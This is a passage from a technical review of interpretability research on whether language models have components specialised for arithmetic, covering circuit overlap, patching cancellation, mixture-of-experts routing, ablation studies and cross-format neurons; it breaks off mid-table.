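Tasks other than arithmetic also overlap little with one another, so low overlap does not make arithmetic special. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared ten other tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five tested its use, such as recalling capitals or keeping track of objects. Each task's circuit was the smallest one that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The median intersection over union (IoU) between two tasks' circuits was 0.11. Even naming a country's capital and naming the country for a capital, which are nearly the same task, reached only 0.43.

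They also found a circuit for sums such as "25 + 3 =", in Llama-3 8B only. It did not overlap much with any other circuit, including the one for prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18", where the model must continue with a later year. Both tasks depend on the size of numbers and have numerals as answers, yet their circuits were not especially similar. A model may have a different circuit for sums just as it has different circuits for other tasks, such as choosing "she" after "Maria said that".

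Overlap also depends on circuit size. For two of the ten tasks, the circuits contained on average 0.71% and 3.00% of a model's edges. Two circuits of those sizes cannot have an IoU above 0.71/3.00, or about 0.24, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Kisako and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by giving every circuit the same number of edges.

The components that the tasks share are mostly MLPs. In the study by Hanna and colleagues, all ten tasks' circuits included every MLP, and most of the edges common to all tasks ran from one MLP to another, at all depths of the model. Removing these common edges shrank the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered their median intersection over union (IoU) only from 0.11 to 0.10. If arithmetic has its own components in such models, they are therefore unlikely to be whole MLPs and more likely to be attention heads,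 particular connections, or neurons within an MLP.

### Can one task's circuit do another task?

Counting shared edges treats them all as equally important. Kisako and colleagues therefore also tested cross-task faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit for task B performs task A:

F(A, B) = average of [m(A with B's circuit) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Here m is the difference between the logits of the two answers. To compute m(A with B's circuit), the model runs on task A's clean prompt, but every edge outside B's circuit takes its activation from task A's corrupted prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on the corrupted prompt.

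The table gives scores for circuits with 2.5% of the edges. The column for language circuits averages the circuits for verbs, pronouns and categories.

| Model | Sums, own circuit | Sums, spelling-out circuit | Sums, language circuits | Spelling out, own circuit | Spelling out, sums circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
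| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

As noted earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, the spelling-out circuit partly works on sums. This holds in all five models, where it recovered 61 to 85% as much as the sums circuit did. Some of this transfer is unrelated to numbers, since the language circuits also scored about 0.25 on sums in four of the models. But the spelling-out circuit did clearly better than the language circuits in all five. A likely reason is that spelling-out and sums both require moving the numbers to the last position.

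Transfer in the other direction was weaker. On the spelling-out task, the circuit for sums recovered only 13 to 47% as much performance as that task's own circuit. The circuit for sums recovered at most 61% of the full model's performance on sums, while the spelling-out circuit recovered more than 90% on its own task. Sums apparently depend on many more connections, each with a smaller effect.

Kisako and colleagues suggest that the spelling-out circuit may contain edges that spelling out does not need. When they instead used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85 for each task in Qwen3-8B, transfer from spelling out to sums fell. But this also changed the circuits' relative sizes. With 2.5% of the edges, the spelling-out circuit already scored 0.98, so it could presumably shrink, while the circuit for sums scored 0.60 and had to grow. A smaller circuit will usually recover less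 of any task, so the fall does not show that the removed edges were irrelevant to spelling out. Doubling every circuit to 5% of the edges did not change the broad pattern in Qwen3-8B.

In the spelling-out task, the researchers scored only the first token of each answer. For "two times twelve plus three" that token is "two", so the model only had to write the first number as a word. The task is therefore a form of number retrieval, which is a useful control for arithmetic but does not show how a model spells out a whole expression. The researchers later rescored the circuits in Qwen3-8B on complete answers and found broadly similar patterns for the sums in words and the two conversion tasks, but they did not use complete answers to search for new circuits.

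Another result complicates the idea of a single arithmetic system. To calculate 6 + 2 \* 5, a person would first pick out 2 \* 5. The circuit for finding this part scored only 0.03 to 0.29 on sums. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may combine heuristics, like those Nikankin and colleagues described, rather than work through an expression step by step. The reverse test is uninformative because the circuit for sums scored 0.17 to 0.44 on finding the first part, about the same as the circuit for matching verbs to subjects, which scored 0.22 to 0.42.

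The circuits found for word problems are weak evidence of how models solve them, because the models usually got them wrong. Accuracy ranged from 11.4% in Llama-3.1-8B to 36.8% in the two larger Qwen3 models, compared with 66.6% to 96.0% on sums written in digits.

The task groupings also differed between models. Kisako and colleagues grouped the tasks in each model by what the tasks' circuits could do, then compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. Across pairs of models, the index averaged 0.63 with two groups (ranging from 0.29 to 1) and 0.45 with four. The separation between arithmetic and language tasks was more consistent across models than the finer groupings. Llama-3.1-8B differed most from the other models.

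### The cancellation problem

These circuit and patching experiments all compare two prompts that pose the same kind of task. As the first section explained, they therefore cannot detect a signal for arithmetic that is equally strong in both prompts, because it cancels out.

| Experiment | What differs between the two prompts | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues, numbers changed | Numbers | Operator and wording |
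| Stolfo and colleagues, operator changed | Operator | Numbers and the need to calculate |
| Hanna and colleagues, sums | Numbers | Operator and format |
| Kisako and colleagues, sums and spelling out | Numbers and operators | Instruction |
| Kisako and colleagues, word problems | Numbers | Story and question |

The edge score shows why. Suppose the output of component i is the sum of a part t, which means "calculate", and a part n, which depends on the expression:

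output on the clean prompt = t + n(clean)

output on the corrupted prompt = t + n(corrupted)

d(i) = n(clean) − n(corrupted)

The part t does not appear in d(i), so if a component carries only t, d(i) is zero and every edge leaving that component scores zero, however much the later layers depend on it.

The faithfulness test does not reveal the omission. A component that carries only t is left outside the circuit, so the test replaces the activations on its edges with those from the corrupted prompt. Because the corrupted prompt is also a sum, it produces the same t, and the component keeps its full effect. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over arithmetic prompts, which hid such a component in the same way. These methods find the components that handle particular numbers and operators, but can miss any that recognise the task.

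As with the task vectors discussed earlier, changing only the operator does not solve the problem.

Cancellation also affects how to interpret the transfer from spelling out to sums. When the model runs on sums with only the spelling-out circuit intact, the instruction to calculate is still in both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so its effects can reach the circuit along edges that belong to neither task's circuit. The result is therefore consistent with the same components handling the numbers in both tasks while a separate signal determines what they do.

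Different circuits also do not prove that the instruction switches components on and off. A model could always compute 27 from 2 \* 12 + 3, always prepare the word "two" as well, and use the instruction only in the last layers to choose between them. The score for a sum measures effects on 27 and would pick out the edges that compute it, while the score for spelling out measures effects on "two" and would pick out other edges. The two circuits would then differ even though the same components were active for both prompts. The instruction must make a difference somewhere, since the expression is the same, but the circuits do not show where.

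Neuroscientists often locate language areas by comparing brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of non-words, as Hanna and colleagues describe. Visual areas respond to both, so their activity cancels out, leaving the areas that respond more to sentences. A similar test for arithmetic would keep 2 \* 12 + 3 and change only the instruction, so that the processing of the numbers mostly cancelled out and the difference between the tasks remained. Kisako and colleagues already have suitable prompts, but they paired prompts from the same task, sums with sums and spelling out with spelling out.

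This kind of comparison has a weakness that Hanna and colleagues point out in an earlier attempt to find a "language network" in models. That attempt looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between conditions and then set them to zero. Some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so they can show a large difference between almost any two conditions, and zeroing them can damage the whole model. Patching between the two instructions would be a safer test, but it would need several phrasings of each because their wording would still differ.

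### Do some experts specialise in arithmetic?

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to look for specialised components, because they explicitly select some of the components used for each token. These models replace each MLP with several smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a small module called the router scores the experts and selects a few, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per token in each layer. If the model treats arithmetic as a distinct task, its router might send tokens in arithmetic questions to particular experts.

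*Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) found that routing in OLMoE-1B-7B differs by type of prompt. The study used 80 prompts, split equally among mathematics, code, stories and factual questions. It described each prompt by how often the model used each expert in each layer, which gives 1,024 numbers. A linear classifier identified the type of prompt from these numbers with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The types differed most around layer 13.

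Avinash compared the routing with shuffled and random choices of experts, which rules out chance as an explanation. Neither comparison controls for vocabulary, which differs between a mathematics prompt and a story. This is a serious concern because Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, predicted this model's choice of experts at layer 11 from the identity of the current token alone, with an F1 score of 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Features taken from the model's activations, which also reflect context, raised the score to 0.74.

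Lasy and colleagues found little sign that experts specialise in whole subjects. In the larger model gpt-oss-20b, they ran about 10 million tokens from 16 collections of text, including scientific papers, code and legal documents, and calculated for each expert

preference = share of the expert's tokens that come from a collection / share of all tokens that come from it

An expert dedicated to one collection would have a preference far above 1 for that collection and near 0 for the rest, but most of the values were close to 1. "Mixtral of Experts", the paper on an earlier mixture-of-experts model, likewise reported no obvious link between topic and choice of expert.

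Individual experts in gpt-oss-20b handled a mixture of narrow features. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted when each expert at layer 20 would be selected, and sorted them into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with 1 if the expert handled a single subject and 16.6 if features were assigned at random. One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor instructions and to spices and herbs. An expert that helps with sums could therefore have many unrelated uses.

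Specialisation is easier to see in the neurons inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured each neuron's importance in six models for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code:

importance = √[Σ over tokens (routing weight × activation)²] × length of the vector the neuron adds

Zhou and colleagues selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer with the largest contributions. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%. This measure still counts neurons that are equally active on all mathematical text, which could cancel out in a comparison with a corrupted prompt. A neuron can make a large contribution without affecting the answer, but Zhou and colleagues report that the models rely on a domain's top neurons,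 based on experiments that removed them.

Between 13 and 23% of experts held an unusually large share of a given domain's neurons. On new text, the router sent these experts 4 to 26 percentage points more of that domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens. Experts can therefore process text from several subjects and still receive tokens from some subjects more often, which reconciles Avinash's result with that of Lasy and colleagues.

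Zhou and colleagues also found that the top neurons depended on format. Those for multiple-choice questions and free-form text in the same domain overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 61 to 67% for samples in the same format. Part of the difference between mathematics and other domains could therefore come from how mathematical texts look. Vocabulary is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because the domains still differed when the researchers considered only tokens that appear in all of them.

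A component that responds strongly to mathematical text is also not necessarily specialised for calculation. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters and an experimental router, in which one expert received 65% of the number and mathematics tokens but also 78% of the code tokens. The number and mathematics category appears to include numbers unrelated to arithmetic, such as dates. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examines an expert in the last layer of OLMoE that responds most strongly to mathematical symbols such as C and k. Its output mainly favours tokens that continue or close an expression in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas. This expert could help to write out a proof that contains no arithmetic, and would probably contribute little to the story about Mira's stamps.

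None of these studies gave a model the same numbers with and without a need to calculate. A simple test would compare the experts that the router selects for the tokens in "37 + 25" after "Calculate:" and after "Copy:". Those tokens are the same in both prompts, so they could not explain any difference in the experts selected. The router's choices can be recorded without changing the model's computation.

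## Does removing arithmetic components leave other abilities intact?

In the few studies of this question, other abilities often survive the removal of components that matter for arithmetic. In five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, researchers eliminated nearly all performance on school mathematics, while reading comprehension and general knowledge fell about as much as after random damage. This does not yet show that arithmetic has its own components, because arithmetic also tends to fail early when the damage is not aimed at it, and no study has damaged language in the same model and found arithmetic intact.

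### What selective damage can show

An ablation that harms task A but spares task B is a single dissociation. It suggests that the removed part serves A and not B. But the same result can occur when both tasks use the same components, if A needs more of them intact. For example, suppose a model needs at least 90% of some shared components to add correctly, but only 50% to write a decent summary. Removing 30% of them would make it fail at addition while it could still write decent summaries.

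A double dissociation adds the reverse result, in which another ablation of the same model harms B and spares A. Damage to the shared components in this example could not produce that result, because any loss that takes the model below 50% also takes it below 90%. A double dissociation therefore counts against the idea that A is simply easier to break. A and B may still share most of their components and differ in a few.

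Arithmetic is likely to be more fragile than abilities such as summarising, because a sum has only one right answer among hundreds of numerals. An answer of 61 instead of 62 is marked wrong, while a slightly worse summary can still be acceptable. Benchmarks can exaggerate this difference. A model that has completely lost an ability still scores about 25% on four-option questions by guessing, but close to zero on questions that require it to write a number.

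### Pruning the weights that matter for mathematics

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for individual weights that matter for mathematics and not for other language tasks. Their method, MathNeuro, works like this:

1. Run the model on a sample of GSM8K problems, usually 500. Do the same with questions from RACE, a test of reading comprehension, or MMLU, a test of general knowledge.
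2. Give each weight in the attention modules and MLPs a score for each set of questions:

   S(i, j) = Σ over questions |W(i, j)| × ‖X(j)‖

W(i, j) is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X(j)‖ is the overall size of input j across the question's tokens. In each layer, the method lists the K% of weights with the highest scores for mathematics and the K% with the highest scores for the other task. It then removes from the mathematics list every weight that is also on the other list, and sets the weights that remain on the mathematics list to zero.

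A weight's size |W| is the same for every question, so its two scores can differ only because of its inputs. MathNeuro therefore picks out weights whose inputs are more active on mathematical text. Those inputs might respond to the need to calculate, or to digits or the layout of a worked solution.

The models were Phi 1.5 and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B. K ranged from 1% in Llama 3.1 8B to 15% in Llama 3.2 1B. For Llama 3.2 1B, the final list held 1.84% of all parameters when RACE was the other task and 1.51% when MMLU was. Christ and colleagues plot the scores before and after pruning but do not list them, and they describe the loss on GSM8K as nearly complete in all five models. Pruning lowered scores on RACE and MMLU about as much as zeroing the same number of random weights did. When they left out step 4, pruning destroyed the other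 abilities too.

Step 4 protects the weights that matter most for the control task, so the method itself produces some of the selectivity. Christ and colleagues partly answered this objection by testing the pruned models on eight further benchmarks. Mathematical performance again collapsed, while the other abilities mostly held up. One of the five non-mathematical benchmarks, a test of dialogue, is uninformative because the models never scored above chance on it.

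A more serious problem is that the benchmarks differ in what the model has to write. GSM8K requires a worked solution, while RACE and MMLU require only a choice between options. When Llama 3.2 1B attempted a GSM8K problem after pruning, its output became incoherent. If each token of a 100-token solution had a 1% chance of derailing it, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of solutions would avoid derailing, while the same damage would barely affect multiple-choice scores. Performance also collapsed on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, so pruning probably damaged more than the model's ability to write out solutions. But none of the benchmarks consisted of bare sums, so the pruned models may still have been able to add 37 and 25.

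In another test, Christ and colleagues strengthened the weights instead of removing them. Multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the 8B model, raised GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points and left RACE and MMLU scores about the same. Fragility cannot explain this improvement, but the gain is only 6 to 12 of the 200 test questions, and the researchers had searched for the multiplier and the value of K that worked best. Scaling random weights also helped in some models.

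Researchers could easily use the method to run the missing reverse test, by pruning the weights found only on the reading list and checking whether RACE scores fall while GSM8K scores hold steady. Both lists in step 3 have the same length, so removing the weights they share leaves the same number on each. Christ and colleagues leave the use of MathNeuro on other abilities to future work.

### Attention heads that matter for one operation

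Smaller ablations show more clearly what arithmetic itself depends on. In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) disabled each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-7B in turn and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems, some in digits and some in number words. Disabling a single head lowered accuracy by at most 2% for 976 of the heads, and by 10 points or more for only three.

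| Accuracy (%) | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 96.8 | 94.4 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| Without head 22 of layer 17 | 42.9 | 72.3 | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| Without head 9 of layer 15 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| Without head 19 of layer 14 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 51.3 | 13.8 |

These figures show a double dissociation between addition and division, rather than between arithmetic and other abilities. Removing the head in layer 17 more than halves accuracy on addition but barely affects division, while removing the head in layer 14 ruins division but barely affects addition. The pattern therefore cannot be explained by one operation being easier to disrupt than the other. It is evidence against the idea that all four operations depend equally on a single arithmetic unit.

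Yu and Ananiadou tested the head ablations only on arithmetic, so their results do not show that the heads serve only arithmetic. They suggest that the heads store memorised one-digit facts, such as 5 + 2 = 7, because removing the most important head reduced addition accuracy by 59.2 points for digits that need no carry and by 57.1 points for digits that do. But removing a head that only brought one of the numbers to the last position would cause the same pattern, since the model needs both numbers to compute either kind of digit. Nikankin and colleagues found heads of this kind in Llama 3 8B, each copying information from one number or the operator to the last position. The model might also use such a head when asked to repeat a number.

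Yu and Ananiadou then traced which neurons depend on the head in layer 17. Their comparative neuron analysis measures a neuron's importance by how much its output raises the log probability of the answer:

importance = log P(answer, neuron's output added) − log P(answer, neuron's output left out)

They calculated each neuron's importance in the intact model and again with the head disabled, then ranked the neurons by how much their importance fell. For "3+5=", the top neuron was in layer 28, and its importance fell from 0.82 to 0.13. Across all one-digit additions and subtractions, ablating the 99 top-ranked neurons for each problem made every answer wrong. Ablating all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 cut accuracy by only 3.9%.

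However, the ranking favours neurons that promote one particular answer. The top neuron for "3+5=" raises the logits of "8", "eight", "VIII" and the words for eight in French, German and Italian. It looks like a neuron for the number eight, which the model might also need when asked how many legs a spider has. Removing it would prevent the model from giving the answer even if it could still add.

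### Narrow rules without a general signal

Nikankin and colleagues matched such neurons in Llama 3 8B to the numerical patterns described in the first section. They recorded each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, and gave the neuron a label such as "the first number is even" if more than 60% of the prompts that activated it most strongly fitted that pattern. For neurons that promote answers directly, they also considered how much the neuron raised the logit of each correct answer.

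The average fall of 29 points in accuracy reported earlier came from zeroing all the neurons with one label and testing 100 prompts that fitted the pattern. Accuracy fell less on average on 100 control prompts that did not fit it. The researchers then listed, for each prompt, every pattern that the calculation fits, zeroed some of the neurons with those labels, and checked the answer. Accuracy fell much further than when they zeroed the same number of neurons with labels that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested.

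Fragility does not predict these results, because all the prompts are calculations that differ only in their numbers. Each neuron is specialised for a narrow range of cases. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for any one operation matter only for that operation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies a finer division in Llama 3 8B, with separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. One neuron in layer 15 responds when the second number ends in 2, and another in layer 21 responds when the result ends in 6. In layers 15 to 17, the 50 highest-ranked neurons for a digit in addition overlapped by 2% to 36% with the 50 highest-ranked for the same digit in subtraction.

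If researchers deleted all these neurons at once, the model would lose most of its arithmetic but could probably still answer questions about capital cities, which barely activate these neurons. The result would look the same as if they had removed an arithmetic module. Yet none of the deleted neurons need represent "this is arithmetic" or switch the others on. Similarly, erasing every entry in a multiplication table makes the table useless, though no single entry represents multiplication in general. Even perfectly selective damage would therefore show only that arithmetic depends on its own components, not whether the model recognises the task.

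The rules also explain why small ablations have so little effect. Suppose the correct answer is 62, five neurons each add 1 to its logit, and two of those neurons also add 1 to the logit of 61. The correct answer then leads by 5 to 2. Removing one of the three neurons that favour only 62 reduces the lead to 4 to 2, so the model still answers correctly. The two answers tie only when all three are removed.

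Nikankin and colleagues ran these ablations on arithmetic prompts only, so the results do not show what else the neurons do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) suggests that damaging them would impair more than ordinary sums. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that matter for addition. With every other neuron in that layer's MLP set to zero, the model still got 86% of additions right, compared with 95% when intact. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, 16, 15 and 26 neurons mattered respectively, and all but one of them were among the same 28. Calculating a month requires addition, but the answer is not a numeral, so the neurons' common role cannot be to signal that a numeral is expected. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* similarly reports that removing neurons shared by symbols, code and word problems rapidly degrades arithmetic, while removing random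 neurons has little effect.

### Damage that was not aimed at arithmetic

If arithmetic is fragile, it should fail early even when researchers choose what to remove without considering arithmetic. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) made models smaller by removing whole layers, either those that changed the residual stream least on ordinary text or the last ones.

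Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy on simple calculations from 72.5% to 29% across three model families. The questions were of the form "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and the model had only to choose a digit from 0 to 9, so random guessing would score about 10%. Retraining the pruned models on answers written by the original ones raised accuracy only to 51.1%. Performance on multiple-choice benchmarks recovered better. After similar retraining, a pruned Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original performance on those benchmarks, but only 63.4% on tasks that required it to write an answer.

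Removing one layer at a time gives the fairest comparison, because every task is then tested with the same layer missing. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, removing certain layers caused sharp drops on GSM8K and on a programming benchmark, while the models' summaries of news articles remained largely stable. Errors building up over longer answers don't fully explain the drops, because removing layers near the middle of Llama also substantially reduced performance on the simple calculations, which need only one token. Some removals also left models unable to close brackets correctly in code. If a single dissociation, in which one ability fails while another survives, were enough to show a separate module, these results would imply a module for brackets as well as one for arithmetic.

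Untargeted damage can thus look like the removal of a specialised component, but such a component may still exist. The worst losses occurred at particular layers, as they would if those layers held something that arithmetic needs. In Llama-3-8B, for example, Mamidanna and colleagues found that sums depend heavily on attention in layer 15, where the last position starts to receive information about the numbers. Removing such a layer entirely would also remove any specialised heads in it.

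One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether a targeted ablation harms arithmetic more than an untargeted one that does equal harm to other tasks. MathNeuro partly passes this test. Pruning random weights lowered RACE and MMLU scores about as much as targeted pruning did but did not eliminate mathematical ability, so general fragility is unlikely to explain the whole result. The comparison is only approximate, because multiple-choice scores may miss damage that would disrupt a written solution.

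Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, damaged arithmetic while trying to remove something else. They wanted to stop OLMo-2 7B from reciting passages of its training data. They wrote each MLP weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W = Σ C(i, j) · u(i) v(j)ᵀ

where each piece reads the input along the direction v(j) and writes to the output along u(i). They then ranked the pieces by the product λ(i) · μ(j). Here μ(j) is the average squared size of the input along v(j), and λ(i) is the average squared sensitivity of the model's prediction error to changes along u(i). A low product means that the piece makes little difference to predictions on average. The researchers kept the highest-ranked pieces and deleted the rest.

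The edit suppressed recitation but also consistently harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts from memory. Logical reasoning stayed intact and sometimes improved, as did the ability to answer factual questions when the prompt supplied the relevant information.

The ranking suggests an explanation, because directions used on few tokens tend to rank low. For example, an input direction with a squared size of 100 on one token in 10,000 and zero on all the others has an average of 0.01, far below that of a direction with a squared size of 1 on every token. The edit would therefore tend to delete it even if one kind of task depended on it entirely. Calculations are a small part of ordinary text, and a neuron that responds only when the second number ends in 2 would be active even more rarely. Merullo and colleagues likewise conclude that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialised, narrowly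 used directions. They also found that the tasks that activated the deleted pieces most strongly tended to suffer most, which would not be expected from general fragility.

However, the edit damaged fact recall as well as arithmetic. Both require the model to supply the answer from its own weights, whereas the tasks that survived let it work from what the prompt provides. Answer type does not explain the difference between recalling a fact and reading it from the prompt, since both can have the same answer. The matching control for sums would be a task in which the model retrieves a number from the prompt. If the model could still do this after the edit, arithmetic would differ from number retrieval in the same way that recalling a fact differs from looking it up.

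### Removing language first

The reverse half of a double dissociation requires damage that impairs language but spares arithmetic. According to studies cited in *The LLM Language Network* (2025), patients with damage confined to the brain's language areas can lose much of their language and still calculate. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, who wrote the paper, looked for a counterpart to these areas in language models.

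They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and selected the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit here is one entry of the residual stream after one layer, so Llama-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 of them. Zeroing the most selective 0.125% (about 164 units in Llama-3-8B) clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks across ten models, while zeroing the same number of random units had little effect. With 1% of its units zeroed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of".

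As described earlier, Hanna and colleagues criticised the method AlKhamissi and colleagues used to select units because it tends to pick out unusually large values. They add that even storing such values less precisely can be disastrous for a model. The comparison with random units did not control for the size of these values. In the study's favour, the selected units responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, and random units did not show the same pattern. But a unit's stronger response to sentences does not show which abilities the model would lose if that unit were removed.

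The damaged models were tested only on language. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that the separation found in the brain "is not evident in LLMs", because a model that cannot understand its input cannot do any task presented in words. This explanation is plausible for the story about Mira's stamps, but less obvious for "37 + 25 =", which contains no words. If a model could no longer finish a sentence but still answered 62, that result would provide the missing half of the double dissociation.

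AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units involved in demanding reasoning by comparing activations on hard and easy sums. Only three of ten models showed the expected drop in performance on MATH, a benchmark of harder mathematics problems, when these units were removed. A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Zeroing the units that responded most to hard sums did not hurt MATH performance significantly more than zeroing random units, and zeroing the least active units hurt it more. Zeroing the arithmetic units also hurt performance on questions about people's beliefs more than zeroing the units selected for those questions.

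These failures are only weak evidence against specialised components. Comparing hard sums with easy ones has the cancellation problem described earlier, since both are arithmetic. Zeroing is also a crude intervention, because it would have greatly changed any "least active" units that had large negative values.

### Is there a double dissociation in any one model?

No two of these studies form a double dissociation between arithmetic and another ability. The closest pair both tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Christ and colleagues removed some of its weights, and the model lost mathematical ability but largely kept its reading and general knowledge. It lost language ability when AlKhamissi and colleagues removed some of its units. But nobody measured arithmetic after the loss of language, and the two studies used different kinds of ablation and different tests.

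The layer-pruning study offers slight evidence of the reverse pattern. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the model's text became far more repetitive, but its benchmark scores did not drop. In Llama and Qwen, by contrast, some removals caused mathematics to collapse while the text remained largely fluent. However, these results come from different models, and they do not show a loss of language in Mistral, which still gave a valid response before it began to ramble. A complete test would apply both ablations to one model and score each on the same tasks, as in the design set out later.

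## Is arithmetic one category across digits, words, code and stories?

Arithmetic looks like one category in the network's late layers and like several in earlier ones. In three Llama 3 models, a calculation depends on many of the same late-layer neurons whether it is written in symbols, in Python or as a short story. There is much less evidence that the models represent all three formats as arithmetic before they start to calculate.

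### One calculation in three formats

The most direct comparison is in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. The researchers gave the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B the same additions, subtractions, multiplications and whole-number divisions as symbols, Python code and word problems. Every answer was a single numeral. For each operation and format, they kept 200 prompts that the model solved, using half to find important neurons and half to test them.

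They first trained a separate probe for each format at each layer to read the answer from the last token. In each model, accuracy first passed 50% at the same layer for all three formats, which was layer 19 in Llama-3-8B and layers 18 and 14 in the two smaller models. As noted earlier, though, separate probes cannot show that the answer takes the same form in each format.

To find the neurons involved, the researchers did the following in each layer from 16 on:

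1. Estimate how much each neuron's activation at the last token affects the answer, and keep the top 2,000.
2. Replace each of these activations with its value from a paired prompt that has a different answer, and measure the indirect effect exactly, with Stolfo and colleagues' formula.
3. Rank the neurons by this effect and take the top k, separately for symbols, code and stories.
4. Keep the neurons that appear in all three lists.

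The lists overlapped most at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as they grew longer. Random lists would overlap more as they grew, so the most important neurons are the ones that the formats tend to share. The reported shared circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B has 784 neurons, about 0.3% of the MLP neurons in those layers.

When all the other MLP neurons in these layers were replaced with their averages, the shared neurons preserved nearly all of the correct answer's normalised logit for addition and subtraction once the lists held 100 to 500 neurons per layer. For multiplication and division, the logit recovered more gradually as the lists grew. Removing only the shared neurons had the opposite effect.

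The score somewhat overstates the shared neurons' contribution. A score of zero corresponds to a model in which averages replace every attention head and MLP neuron, but the test left all the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact. Those parts account for some of the recovery, so the comparison with random neurons, which did worse throughout, is more informative than the score. The averages also came from arithmetic prompts, the same limitation as in Nikankin and colleagues' circuit.

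The shared neurons tend to respond to the same numerical patterns in every format. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the labelled neurons had the same pattern type in all three formats, compared with 5.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For multiplication, the figures were 20.1% and 2.4%. Some of this agreement is automatic, because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream and so promotes much the same numerals in any format. The labels about results depend partly on that vector.

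### Repairing a failed calculation

Models sometimes solve a calculation in one format and fail it in another. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of 2,520 multiplications as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token of a solved prompt into a failed prompt with the same numbers.

With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80 to 85% of multiplication errors. For division, it corrected about 90% when the solved prompt was a word problem, but the results were less consistent when it was code. Random neurons corrected almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the formats mostly use the same circuit, and that a failure means the circuit is in the wrong state.

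The repairs could succeed even if the two runs worked quite differently. Suppose that a model solves the story about Mira's stamps but answers 61 to "37 + 25 =". In any one layer, inserting the story's activations changes the vector at the last position by

Σ [a(i, solved) − a(i, failed)] · v(i)

where a(i) is the activation of neuron i and v(i) is the fixed vector it adds. If the story activated neurons that favour numbers in the sixties and numbers ending in 2, this change pushes the failed run towards 62, however that run arrived at 61. The insertion covers layers 16 to 31, and a probe can read the answer from layer 19. Nearly four fifths of the labels on the shared addition neurons, when the prompts were symbols, describe the result and not the numbers to be added. So the patch may simply deliver the answer.

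A failed run may also need only a small change to produce the right answer. Sun and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 2B to read the first digit of the correct sum, using a set of additions of which the model got about half wrong. The best probes were right more than 90% of the time, so they must have been right on at least about 80% of the model's errors. If Llama's failed runs contain a similar trace of the right answer, strengthening it could be enough.

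Solved prompts with different numbers would help distinguish between the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the failed prompt is "37 + 25 =".

| Numbers in the solved story | If the neurons carry the answer | If they carry a general signal to calculate |
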